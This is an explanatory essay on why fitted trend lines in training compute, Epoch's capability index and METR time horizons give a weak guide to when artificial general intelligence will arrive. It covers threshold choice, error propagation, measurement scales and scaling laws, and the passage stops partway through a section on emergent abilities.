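# Why a fitted trend line is a weak guide to the date of artificial general intelligence

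## How a trend line is turned into a date

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, though researchers dispute the exact meaning. Predicting when it will arrive has become a small field that uses surveys of researchers, prediction markets and mathematical models. In the simplest method, which is also a common one, a forecaster draws a line through the past values of a quantity that has grown steadily as AI has improved, extends the line, and notes when it reaches a value chosen to represent AGI.

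The past data do not show that last value, the point on the vertical axis that corresponds to AGI, because nobody has yet plotted an agreed example of AGI. Two forecasters can therefore agree on every data point and on the fitted line, and still predict dates decades apart.

### The quantity, the curve and the threshold

A forecast of this kind has three parts: a measured quantity, a curve fitted to its past values, and a threshold, which is the value the forecaster takes to mark the arrival of AGI.

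Forecasters often extrapolate training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Outsiders can estimate it, and it has grown enormously. In mid-2026, Epoch AI, a research group that keeps databases on AI progress, put the largest training run it knew of at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Another measure of a model's size is its parameter count, the number of values that training adjusts.

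Both of these leave out improvements in method. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. If a new technique gets the same result from half the operations, a run that uses it counts double. Suppose training compute doubles every six months and better algorithms add one more doubling each year. Effective compute then doubles three times a year, or once every four months.

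Compute and parameters describe what developers put into a model. To plot what the model can do, forecasters use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on which researchers score models. Scores on a single benchmark are awkward to extrapolate because they can't exceed a maximum. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, accuracy rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% in 2024, according to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues' (2026) review for the research organisation RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. A straight line through those two figures passes 100% less than two years later. To plot ability over a long period, forecasters therefore prefer scales with no maximum, such as the length of task a model can finish.

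According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training compute for frontier language models, the most advanced of their day, has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Growth at a constant percentage rate follows an exponential curve, so the quantity always takes the same time to double. At fivefold growth a year, this doubling time is 5.2 months.

On an ordinary chart, growth like that looks flat for years and then rises too steeply to fit on the page. Forecasters therefore use a logarithmic axis, on which equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Each factor of ten is called an order of magnitude. Exponential growth appears as a straight line on this axis, which is easy to fit with a spreadsheet.

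Nothing in the data requires an exponential, though. In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population, as Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*. Such a hyperbola reaches infinity at a finite time, so it gives a date without needing a threshold. Their fit gave Friday, 13 November 2026, which has passed without the predicted growth.

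A hyperbola grows superexponentially, meaning its doubling time keeps shrinking, so the term "doubling time" becomes ambiguous. Li and colleagues use a doubling time of 4.5 months in a model where the results of AI research speed up further research. Growth becomes infinite in 16.7 months if that figure describes today's rate of growth, and in 19 months if it describes how long the next doubling will actually take. They offer these numbers as an illustration, not a forecast.

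The threshold has to come from outside the curve. Some achievements have an obvious one, such as beating the world chess champion, but for AGI somebody has to choose. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) places AGI at 0.50 on a capability scale from 0, today's level, to 1, the limit of the current way of doing research. He is unusually plain that this is a choice, describing the thresholds as "externally specified" and the value as illustrative. His equations determine how fast the curve reaches 0.50, and they would work just as well with AGI at 0.3 or 0.7.

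### The crossing date

Write t₀ for the present date, Q₀ for the present value of the quantity, D for its doubling time and Q* for the threshold. By a later date t the quantity has doubled (t − t₀)/D times, so its value is

Q(t) = Q₀ × 2^((t − t₀)/D).

The crossing date T is the moment at which Q(T) equals Q*. Dividing both sides by Q₀ gives the factor by which the quantity still has to grow, and taking the logarithm to base 2 turns that factor into a number of doublings. Solving for T then gives

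T = t₀ + D × log₂(Q*/Q₀).

In words, the wait is the number of doublings still to come multiplied by the time each one takes.

If a hypothetical quantity doubles every six months, it will reach a threshold of 100 times its present value in about 40 months (6.6 doublings) and a threshold of 1,000 times in about 60 months (10 doublings). Each further factor of ten adds about 20 months. The six-month figure is realistic, since the training compute of notable models has doubled at roughly that pace since 2010, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025).

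Two forecasters can use this same trend line and still disagree about the threshold. If one puts it at 10²⁸ and the other at 10⁴⁰, their thresholds are twelve orders of magnitude apart, or about 40 doublings. At six months per doubling, their forecast dates differ by about 20 years. More data on past growth would not resolve their disagreement.

Some scales grow linearly instead. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score for a model's results across many benchmarks, has risen at the frontier by 14 points a year since September 2024. For a straight line with slope s, the crossing date is T = t₀ + (Q* − Q₀)/s. This formula has no logarithm, but the forecaster still has to supply the threshold Q*, and at the ECI's slope an error of 28 points in Q* moves the date by two years.

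### How errors get into the date

Forecasters can estimate the doubling time fairly well from data, but any error is repeated in every doubling still to come. If the true doubling time is seven months instead of six, the trend will reach a threshold ten doublings away ten months later than forecast, and one 40 doublings away 40 months later.

Epoch AI gives a 90% range of fourfold to sixfold for the yearly growth of frontier training compute, which corresponds to doubling times of 6 to 4.6 months. At those rates, the trend line would cross a threshold a thousandfold increase away in 46 to 60 months, and one a trillionfold increase away in about 15 to 20 years.

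The choice of period can matter more than the statistical range. Amodei and Hernandez found in 2018 that training compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012 (cited by Kwa, West and colleagues in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a 2025 paper from the AI evaluation organisation METR). A thousandfold increase takes 34 months at that pace, but 52 months at the pace Epoch AI finds since 2020.

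The present value can also be uncertain, especially when the quantity is an ability. METR (2026) estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time on software tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% range from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. That range spans about three and a half doublings. Such errors tend to push the results for all models in the same direction, as Kwa and colleagues point out, so they shift the whole line up or down and change its slope much less.

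NIST's *Combining uncertainty components*, a guide from the US standards institute, gives the usual recipe for adding such errors together. Each input contributes its own variance, multiplied by the square of how strongly the result responds to that input. With n for the number of doublings still to come, and on the assumption that the errors are independent, the recipe gives

Var(T) ≈ n² Var(D) + D² Var(log₂ Q₀) + D² Var(log₂ Q*) + V.

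The terms stand for errors in the doubling time, in the present value and in the threshold. V, an addition to the recipe, stands for the chance that the curve has the wrong shape or that growth changes pace. (Because D and Q₀ usually come out of the same fit, a careful forecaster would add a term for the link between them.)

An example with invented numbers shows which term dominates. The doubling time is six months with a standard deviation of half a month, the present value is uncertain by a factor of two, and the best guess for the threshold is ten doublings away. V is zero, which is a generous assumption.

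| Uncertainty in the threshold (one standard deviation) | Standard deviation of the date | Share of the variance due to the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| a factor of 2 | 10 months | 37% |
| a factor of 10 | 21 months | 87% |
| a factor of 1,000 | 60 months | 98% |

Once the threshold is uncertain by a factor of ten, measuring the trend better hardly improves the forecast. In the last row, about a sixth of the probability falls on thresholds below the present value, which would mean that AGI has already arrived. A forecaster who is sure that it hasn't must move that probability to the higher thresholds.

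V is harder to put a number on, but studies of other technologies offer some guidance. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested trend forecasts on the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift: it moves by a steady amount each year plus a random shock, and the shocks never wash out. The forecast error τ years ahead is then

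error = τ × (true slope − estimated slope) + the sum of the shocks along the way.

The part of the forecast error due to the slope grows in proportion to τ, the number of years ahead, while the typical size of the accumulated shocks grows with the square root of τ. Farmer and Lafond mostly estimated the slope from five yearly changes. Their formula then gives a typical error of about 4.5 times the estimated yearly noise at five years ahead and about 14 times at twenty. These are errors in the height of the line, and dividing them by the yearly growth rate roughly converts them into errors in the date.

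Published charts often have a shaded band around the trend line. The band usually shows only the error of fit, meaning how far the line could move given the scatter of the past points, but readers easily take it for the full uncertainty. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, observed that the usual ranges are calculated as if the best-fitting model were correct and tend to be too narrow, because forecasts of new data often do worse than the fit to old data would suggest. According to R-bloggers' *Prediction intervals too narrow* (2014), the 95% ranges from one common family of forecasting models may contain the outcome only 71% to 87% of the time, even when forecasting the next values of an ordinary data series.

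Kwa and colleagues chart when AI might manage month-long software tasks, with an 80% range about two years wide. They say in the caption that this range leaves out future changes in the trend and doubts about whether their test tasks resemble real work, and that these account for "the majority of our uncertainty".

*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of METR's data, gives some idea of how much the shape of the curve alone can change the date. It fits four shapes to the same results, all about equally well. The exponential reaches tasks that take a person one month in September 2028 on average, and a superexponential curve reaches them ten months earlier, in November 2027. For tasks of 125 years, the average dates are July 2032 and December 2029, two and a half years apart. A curve that levels off almost never reaches either threshold.

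*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) favours an S-shaped curve, which levels off. It fitted one to METR's data in February 2026 and forecast a plateau in the near future. No plateau had appeared on the ECI by early November 2026, when Epoch AI still reported a rise of 14 points a year at the frontier. One failed forecast doesn't establish that growth is exponential.

With more work, a forecaster could widen the band to allow for different trend shapes and for breaks in the trend. But they couldn't estimate the error in the threshold from the fit, because the fit uses only past values of the quantity, and the threshold isn't one of them.

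### The reply from steepness

Defenders of trend forecasts can fairly reply to much of this that on a steep exponential, even a large error in the threshold changes the date only a little. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) says that if its own measurements are all wrong by a factor of ten, the arrival date moves by only about two years. The formula gives the same result, since a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings and METR had found a doubling time of about seven months.

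For frontier training compute, which grows faster, a tenfold error shifts the date by 17 months, and a thousandfold error by a little over four years. Many common criticisms of the measurements therefore make little difference to the date. If the people METR timed were too slow, or its tasks were too tidy, and the effect was to inflate every measurement by a constant factor, correcting for it would move the date by a year or two at most, unless the factor was very large.

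This gives less protection when the quantity grows more slowly. Epoch AI also tracks the computing power AI chips provide per dollar, which doubles only every 1.7 years. A tenfold error in that quantity shifts the projected date by almost six years.

The reply also depends on conditions that forecasts of AGI may not meet. One is that the threshold is finite. Kwa and colleagues say that an AGI could technically have an infinite time horizon, their term for the length of task a model can complete. An exponential never reaches infinity, so on that view the formula gives no date. The forecaster then has to switch to a superexponential curve, and the date depends on the curve's exact shape, which the data do little to determine.

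The threshold must also be a value of the quantity plotted, as it is in Epoch AI's projection of how many notable models will have used more than 10²⁶ operations in training. The first in its dataset was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, and if the trend continues, there will be around 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. This threshold is an amount of compute, so the only real question is how fast compute grows. AGI, however, is defined by what a system can do. Sarma and colleagues caution that the level of inputs does not determine capability, and if AGI depends on something other than the quantity plotted, no point on the axis corresponds to it.

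To turn a trend line into a date, forecasters need to know the threshold to within a few orders of magnitude. A steep trend crosses each order of magnitude quickly, but even at fivefold growth a year, crossing twelve takes 17 years.

Finally, the growth has to continue at its present pace until the crossing, and growth in compute may not. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of that growth since 2018, and Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months stop making economic sense, a limit that developers would reach around 2027 on current trends. They could compensate with more chips. But Epoch AI also notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have been expanding their computing power faster than the world as a whole, which they can't do forever. Once they hold a much larger share of the total, their growth will depend more directly on how fast the industry can produce chips.

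A slowdown has a large effect on the date. In the invented example, suppose the doubling time lengthens from six months to twelve after two years. The trend then reaches the thousandfold level after 96 months instead of 60. Errors also matter more, because each order of magnitude now takes 40 months instead of 20.

### The argument in premises

The argument against using a trend line to predict when AGI will arrive combines this arithmetic with claims about AI that the arithmetic can't prove or disprove. Most of the dispute is about premises 2 to 4.

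1. A trend line gives a date for AGI only once somebody has chosen a value on its axis to stand for AGI.
2. On the scales that track ability, nobody has shown that equal steps mean equal gains, so the distance left to AGI has no settled size.
3. Training compute does have well-defined units, but nobody can yet work out from an amount of compute which abilities a model will have.
4. Forecasters disagree about what AGI means. Even for a single meaning, they do not know which value on the axis marks it, and their uncertainty can span many orders of magnitude.
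5. On an exponential trend, each order of magnitude of error in the threshold moves the date by 3.3 doubling times, and the band around the fitted line does not include this error.
6. Therefore a trend line is a weak guide to the date of AGI, however closely it fits the past.

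## Whether AI capability has a scale with equal steps

Training compute is measured in arithmetic operations, each of which is the same amount of computation. AI capability has no established unit like this. A forecaster can still count the benchmark points, ECI points or time-horizon doublings between today's models and a threshold, but the count measures the remaining improvement only if every step represents an equal amount of improvement.

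### What different scales allow

An ordinal scale gives only an order. Places in a race are ordinal, because the winner may have beaten the runner-up by a fraction of a second or by a minute. On an interval scale, one unit means the same amount everywhere. Degrees Celsius work this way, so a room that goes from 10 °C to 20 °C has warmed by as much as one that goes from 20 °C to 30 °C. But the zero is arbitrary, so 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C, and in Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 68 and 50. A ratio scale has equal steps and a true zero. Weight is an example, since a 20-kilogram sack is twice as heavy as a 10-kilogram one in any unit.

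To say that AI progress is slowing is to say that recent gains are smaller than earlier ones, which requires a way to compare their sizes. Suppose a company releases three models a year apart, each better than the last, and we know only their ranking. If we label the models 1, 2 and 3, progress looks steady. If we label them 1, 2 and 4, it seems to be speeding up, and with 1, 10 and 11 it seems to have almost stopped. All three sets of labels fit the ranking equally well, so we can't use the ranking to determine whether progress is slowing.

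On an interval scale, the ratio between two changes is the same whatever the unit. If a pan of water goes from 20 °C to 40 °C to 80 °C, the second rise is double the first, and it is still double in Fahrenheit (36 degrees and then 72). Exponential growth in the strict sense, by a constant percentage, also requires a true zero, because it compares the values themselves. On an interval scale, "exponential" can only mean that the steps grow by a constant factor.

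### From a score to a capability

Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI has steps that represent equal amounts of capability. He starts from two inferences that anyone reading a chart of AI progress has to make. The first is from the score to whatever the test measures, such as skill at answering maths questions. The second is from there to what people care about, such as being good at maths.

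Both inferences preserve order even when the relationships behind them are loose. If one student gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but it would be absurd to conclude that she is 50% better. The size of a gap carries over only if both relationships are almost as exact as a law of nature.

The steps on a scale of ability are sometimes equal. Someone who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional sprinter. Footballers also benefit from running fast, but nobody can say how much better a footballer becomes by taking a second off a sprint time.

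The value of a step can also depend on what the system is used for. An autopilot that handles 99% of situations is useless, so nearly all of its value comes from the last fraction of a percent. For a system that looks for scientific breakthroughs, going from 0% to 1% could matter more than all later gains.

A result from November 2026 shows how weak the second link can be. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a test of six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on the ECI, but none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. The two models' lead on the index is real, but it doesn't measure how far they are from doing the job.

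### How the ECI gets its steps

Many models have taken only some of the benchmarks in the ECI, which numbered 41 in mid-2026 according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The models that have taken several make it possible to work out how hard the benchmarks are relative to one another. The method comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Its central equation is

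score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b (C_m − D_b))).

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that come closest to reproducing all the known scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) first did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

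The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that flattens out near 0% and 100%. Solving for capability shows what it does to the steps:

C_m − D_b = (1/α_b) × ln(score / (1 − score)).

The fraction in the brackets is the odds of success, which are 3 to 1 at a score of 75%. Its logarithm is called the log-odds. On any one benchmark, equal steps in capability are equal steps in log-odds. With a slope of 1, one unit of capability raises a model's score from 50% to 73%, a second raises it to 88%, and a third to 95%. These gains of 23, 15 and 7 percentage points count as equal steps in capability because the logistic function defines them that way.

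The size of the steps depends on the function chosen. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which makes the rise from 50% to 73% count about three times as much as the rise from 88% to 95%. Lewis points out that the straight line fits the scores just as well, accounting for 86.8% of the variation in them, compared with 86.4% for the logistic function. The data therefore don't show which function's steps are truly equal.

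Benchmarks also differ in slope, meaning how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning tasks) and ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles). Going from a score of 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. At the current rate of 14 points a year, that is two and a half years of progress for WeirdML and eleven months for ARC-AGI.

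The zero and the size of the unit are free choices, as they are with temperature, and they don't affect whether the steps are equal. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of the WinoGrande benchmark to zero, which put GPT-5 at about 2.65. Epoch AI now rescales the numbers so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to its *FAQ*. *FrontierCS 2* (2026) uses a similar index for computer-science research, with ten points per logit, the unit of log-odds, and the model Kimi K2.7 at zero.

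Lewis concedes that replacing the logistic function with another reasonable curve would change the broad picture little. He replaced each model's ECI with its rank and got a very similar chart, with a correlation of about 0.97. This offers limited reassurance because ranks don't have equal steps. Releasing one much stronger model would raise the top rank by one, whereas releasing a hundred small upgrades that led to the same model would raise it by a hundred.

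He objects more strongly to the assumption that every benchmark has the same curve, apart from being shifted or stretched. The fit relies on this assumption to separate progress in the models from changes in the benchmarks. If models improved less each year while each new benchmark separated them over a narrower range of ability, scores on the newest tests could keep climbing at the same pace. Without the shared curve, no statistical method could distinguish this from steady progress. Methods that drop the assumption, such as Mokken scaling, recover only the order of the models.

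The equation also gives each model a single capability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic and say they chose it for simplicity. In their data, Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. A model's score therefore depends partly on which benchmarks the index includes. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's model Mythos represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which uses different benchmarks. Outside estimates for Epoch AI's version put Mythos on trend.

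### Michell's objection

Psychologists argued over whether mental traits can be measured in equal steps long before anyone tested language models. Joel Michell objects that psychometrics, the measurement of mental traits, assumes equal steps when it should test for them. Its practitioners fit test results with a model that already treats a trait such as intelligence as a quantity with equal steps, so the output has equal steps too.

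Michell also raises the paradox that a perfect test would have no interval scale. For each question on such a test, everyone above a certain ability would pass and everyone below it would fail. Someone who passed the ten easiest questions would rank above someone who passed nine, but their results wouldn't show how far apart the questions were in difficulty. The interval scale would therefore depend on people making mistakes, which is odd if it is a property of the trait.

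Lewis thinks success rates may offer a way to measure AI capability on a scale with equal steps. A question that a model passes 70% of the time gives more information than one it always passes or always fails, because the success rate shows how close the model's ability is to the question's difficulty. The method works if the failures reflect the model's ability, but not if they come from noise in the measurement.

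Even a sound interval scale might measure the wrong thing. If all benchmarks had the same slope, one more unit of capability would multiply the odds of success by the same factor on every question. Elo ratings in chess work this way, so a gap of 100 points means the same chance of winning at any level. Winning games is almost the same thing as being good at chess, but answering benchmark questions is less closely tied to being good at mathematics, so equal steps in benchmark performance needn't be equal steps in mathematical ability.

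### A straight line and an exponential from the same results

The ECI has risen in a straight line since late 2024, suggesting steady improvement, while METR's time horizon curves upwards ever more steeply on a linear scale, suggesting explosive growth. Lewis argues that both show essentially the same trend, measured on different scales.

METR's equation is almost the same as the ECI's:

P(success) = σ(α (log h − log t)),

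where σ is the logistic function, t is the time a task takes a skilled person, and h is the model's time horizon. The logarithm of t takes the place of difficulty, and the logarithm of h takes the place of capability.

A hypothetical test shows why log h is nearly a straight-line function of the raw score. Its tasks take a person 1 second, 2 seconds, 4 seconds and so on up to about 18 hours, and each of these 17 lengths accounts for an equal share of the tasks, about 6%. A model that can do every task up to its horizon and none beyond it gains about 6 percentage points each time its horizon doubles. If its score rises steadily by 12 points a year, its horizon doubles about every six months, so the same answers produce linear growth in the score and exponential growth in the horizon.

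METR's real tasks are less tidy, but Lewis finds the same rate in METR's results, where each doubling of the time horizon goes with a rise of about 6 percentage points in score.

The ECI lines up with both. Epoch AI says that when the index launched, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, a gain of 14 points a year means 2.8 doublings, or about sevenfold growth in the horizon each year. Ho and colleagues tested the link by fitting a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon for about 60% of the models, then checking it on the rest. They report that the line accounted for 85% of the variation.

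Treating hours as equal steps in capability implies, strangely, that one update added more capability than the whole history of computing before it. In the figures Lewis uses, Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of about 5 hours and its successor, Opus 4.6, has one of about 12. Lewis admits that Opus 4.6 was somewhat above trend and that estimates at these lengths are very uncertain. But in any steady exponential, the latest doubling adds as much as everything before it.

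He suspects that the exponential trend comes from how people work. As a task gets harder, the time a person needs multiplies, and a more able person is faster by some factor. METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as the people it hired when both did the same tasks from METR's codebase, but few people would call them ten times as capable. On this view, the logarithm of the horizon tracks capability more closely than the horizon itself does.

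Employers pay for labour by the hour, so someone who cares about economic output could reasonably value a task twice as much if it takes twice as long. Lewis grants this argument for the opposite view, but a model that can do an eight-hour task can't necessarily do a day's work.

### One benchmark, three dates

Suppose the best score on a benchmark is 50% one year, 60% the next and 70% the year after, and a forecaster wants to know when a model will reach 99%. The table shows the forecasts made by extending a straight line from the last score on three different axes, using the average yearly gain so far and natural logarithms.

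| Axis on which the line is straight | Gain per year | Distance from 70% to 99% | Years to reach 99% | Predicted score after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 10 points | 29 points | 2.9 | 100% |
| Log-odds | 0.42 | 3.75 | 8.8 | 89% |
| Logarithm of the error rate | 0.26 | 3.40 | 13.3 | 86% |

There is a reason to use each axis. The score is the simplest choice. Log-odds, which the ECI's equation also uses, account for the 100% limit on scores. The third axis, on which the error rate falls by the same percentage every year, would suit someone who pays for every failure.

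The three scores are not enough to determine which axis is right. A straight line from 50% to 70% passes through 60.4% in the middle year if the axis is log-odds, and through 61.3% if it is the logarithm of the error rate. The actual score was 60%, but chance alone typically moves a score on a 500-question test by about two points, so the same scores can be consistent with forecasts ten years apart.

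Relabelling an axis doesn't change when a trend crosses a threshold. The straight line on the score axis reaches 99% after 2.9 years. On a log-odds axis, the same trend curves upwards and the threshold becomes 4.6, but the trend still reaches it after 2.9 years. The date changes when the forecaster replaces that curve with a new straight line on the log-odds axis, because the new line is a different prediction about how AI will improve.

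For the same reason, a straight line on the ECI and an exponential in the time horizon don't contradict each other. As long as the conversion between the two measures holds, the trends give the same date for the same threshold.

### The acceleration of 2024

Both measures show progress speeding up in 2024. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began to rise almost twice as fast in April and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October, results it described as consistent. A later Epoch AI analysis instead splits the ECI trend by type of model. Scores rise by 6 points a year for ordinary models and 14 for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A threshold 28 points away would take two years to reach at the faster pace and almost five at the slower one.

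Lewis suggests that the two instruments may agree because their builders made similar choices, which would make their agreement weaker evidence of a real change. Many new benchmarks appeared around 2024, and most of them tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. Adding them to the ECI would weight it towards those skills and make the new models seem to leap ahead. He found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as older ones, or about twice as steep without a statistical adjustment that shrinks all the slopes.

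Very short software actions make up roughly the easiest quarter of METR's test, and longer tasks make up most of the rest. Scores start to rise faster at about the point where models move from the short actions to the longer tasks. Longer tasks may separate models more sharply because each is a chain of steps. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish a 20-step task 36% of the time, and at 97% per step it will finish 54% of the time. Steady improvement on single steps could therefore look like acceleration once models reached the longer tasks.

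Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive. He would expect steeper slopes if the axis had tilted, but also if the new benchmarks were better at distinguishing between models and the ECI allowed for this correctly. Older benchmarks may have shallow slopes because most of the models in the data are too good for them. He chose the 2024 cut-off arbitrarily, looked up some of the release dates himself, and didn't refit the index on the older or newer benchmarks alone.

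Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) offers a partial test. Progress sped up on three of its four measures (the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks) but not on the fourth, which uses only WeirdML. This fits Lewis's explanation, since WeirdML has a shallow slope and a measure based on it alone includes no newer, steeper benchmarks that could make its trend steeper.

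It also fits other explanations. WeirdML gives models five attempts and no outside tools, and developers haven't focused their training on those conditions. Only about a year of its data comes from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. Epoch AI also warns that the three accelerating measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and developers have concentrated training.

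Even if the acceleration is entirely real, the evidence for it comes mainly from two subjects. A forecaster who extends the faster slope to AGI assumes that it also holds for the rest of cognitive work.

### The case for trusting the scale

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear. In theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, and a change in the slope means that progress has sped up or slowed down. Epoch AI limits this claim to the underlying capability and says that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points.

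Several observations support the method. Ho and colleagues chose an S-shaped curve because benchmark scores tend to follow one as computing power grows and as time passes. Their rankings of models broadly match people's experience of using them. Their index also explains 85% of the variation in METR's time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks.

The rankings, however, support only the order. The link with the time horizon shows that two logarithmic scales agree. This is good evidence that they track something in common, but weaker evidence that its steps are equal.

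A scale's step sizes can be compared with how impressive people found each advance, and in one case the two did not match. Ho and colleagues estimate that GPT-5's lead over GPT-4 may be twice GPT-4's lead over GPT-3, but many users found the earlier advance more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many good models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made GPT-5 seem like a smaller advance, or that too little data made the estimates for older models unreliable. Lewis thinks the mismatch shows that the step sizes come from the modelling assumptions.

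The regularity of the trend is a better argument for the ECI. From September 2024 to June 2026, 13 reasoning models set a new record, and all were within about 2.2 points of Epoch AI's fitted line, which is less than two months of progress. If the scale's steps were very unequal, they would have to offset real changes in the pace of progress almost exactly to produce a trend this regular.

This could happen to some extent, because researchers design benchmarks to separate the models available at the time, and the scale therefore develops along with the models. Still, a forecaster who only wants to predict next year's ECI has good reason to extend the line, whether or not the scale has equal steps.

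If this trend continues, a model will score 200 on the ECI in early 2029, but nobody knows what that model will be able to do, or whether it will be AGI. Lewis has no objection in principle to setting a threshold and extending a trend to meet it, but he points out that the threshold is then the only connection between the score and anything people care about.

He doesn't think capability is purely ordinal either. People can often compare the sizes of large gaps, and most would agree that the difference in how democratic the United States and North Korea are is larger than the difference between Iceland and the United States. Similarly, capability is surely closer to linear in the ECI than in the ECI raised to the power of 250. Such comparisons rule out absurd scales, but several reasonable ones remain, and they give different dates.

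AI capability may eventually get a better scale, as temperature did. Early thermometers, like benchmarks, worked only within a limited range, since mercury freezes and alcohol boils at temperatures people want to measure. Neither liquid expands quite evenly, and the two gave systematically different readings. Physicists had no true thermometer to check them against. They improved their instruments and theories together over a long time, until they could use thermodynamics to define a scale that didn't depend on any particular liquid.

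AI researchers have some advantages over psychologists in building such a scale. They can reset a model and test it repeatedly without fatigue, and they can disable parts of it to see what changes. But Lewis expects the job to be harder than it was for physicists measuring temperature. Thermometer liquids all expand nearly in proportion to temperature, whereas AI measures such as the ECI and the time horizon differ in their basic shape. Physicists could also check any thermometer in freezing and boiling water, but AI has very few such fixed points.

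## Why more compute does not say which abilities will appear

A forecaster who plots training compute avoids the problem of unequal steps, but still has to work out which abilities a given amount of compute will produce. Researchers often start by predicting a model's loss, its average error in predicting the next piece of text, from the resources used to train it. They then predict its abilities from its loss. They are much better at predicting loss than abilities.

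### Scaling laws

Loss falls smoothly as developers use larger models, more text and more compute. The part of it that training can remove follows a power law, which means that each tenfold increase in resources shrinks it by about the same percentage. Researchers call such a formula a scaling law. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind and fitted this one:

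L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. Even a perfect predictor would have a loss of 1.69, because nobody can fully predict a writer's next word. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training text grow. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more text.

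The fit implied that developers were making their models too large. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens. With about the same compute, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. Chinchilla did predict text better than Gopher on all 19 parts of a standard collection of text.

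Scaling laws become less accurate when researchers extend them far beyond the runs they were fitted to. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, Li and Maddison (2026) refitted the Chinchilla formula to the smaller runs in the original data and used it to predict runs with up to 50 times as much compute. The formula had matched the full data well, but these predictions were noticeably worse. Their own formula, based on a simplified model of the training process, worked at up to 1,000 times the compute of the runs they fitted it to, though the largest of their models had only 2 billion parameters. Frontier compute grows fivefold a year, so a factor of 50 is about two and a half years of growth and a factor of 1,000 is a little over four. Other tests extrapolate less far. The "far extrapolation" benchmark in *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), for example, has targets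 only 1.7 to 5.4 times beyond the fitted runs, or about a year of growth at most.

### Sudden jumps in ability

A loss of 1.94 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 14.4%, compared with 13.6% at Gopher's predicted loss. Nobody can work out from that figure whether the model can add four-digit numbers. Chinchilla beat Gopher by over 7 percentage points on MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, but the difference varied widely by subject. Chinchilla scored 70% in anatomy, compared with Gopher's 56%, but only 32% in college mathematics, compared with Gopher's 37%. The lower mathematics score could be due to chance, since that part of the test has only 100 questions. Still, nobody could have used the formula to predict that anatomy would improve so much more than other subjects.

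*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected cases in which an ability seemed to appear suddenly. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and it plotted published test results against training compute. Its main chart has eight examples from five model families, all on tasks where the prompt contained a few worked examples.

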